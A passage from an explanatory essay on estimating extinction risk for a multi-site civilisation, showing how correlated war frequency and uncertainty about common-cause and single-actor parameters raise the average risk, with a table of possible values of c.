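Some inputs probably also rise and fall together. Hostile powers might fight more often and put more effort into weapons that exploit shared flaws. Suppose there is an even chance of a calm future, with w = 0.001 and c = 0.00001, and a hostile one, with w = 0.019 and c = 0.00019. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.0001, and multiplying them gives a risk of one in a million a year. But the average risk across the two futures is about 1.8 in a million a year, because the frequent wars and the dangerous flaws occur in the same future.

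### When c is uncertain

The value of 0.0001 for c is a guess, and the true value could plausibly be much higher or lower. Suppose that four values are equally likely, and that the civilisation has a thousand sites and no actors able to destroy everything.

| Possible value of c | Annual risk if it is true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 1% |
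| 0.000001 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |
| 0.00000001 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% |

The average of c is about 0.0025, which gives an annual risk of about one in 40,000. That is 25 times the risk with c at 0.0001, and almost all of the risk comes from the highest value of c. Making the lowest value a million times lower would not noticeably change the average. Even if the highest value had only a 1% chance of being true and the other three shared the remaining 99% equally, it would still account for three quarters of the risk.

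The median of the four values is about 0.00005, a fiftieth of the average. The average is the better guide, for the same reason as in the dispute over war statistics. A reader of *Can a war cause human extinction?* concluded that when one dangerous possibility dominates the average, the priority is to rule it out.

Uncertainty about e can lower the risk over a long period if all the actors share the same unknown value, which might be zero if no weapon could reach everyone. If e is equally likely to be zero or two in a trillion for all of a billion actors, the risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the risk over 1,000 years is about 43%, compared with 63% if e is known to be one in a trillion. Sotos writes that a spread of values for e around the same average can only shorten a civilisation's expected survival. This is right if the actors differ from one another, but not if they share an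 unknown value.

Learning the value of c from wars would be very slow. At w = 0.01, a hundred very large wars would take about 10,000 years. If none of them led to a common-cause loss, the chance that c is 0.01 would fall only from 25% to about 11%. The average value of c would still be about 0.0011, more than ten times the value in the table of cases. Searching the sites for shared software, suppliers and defences could lower the estimate much sooner.
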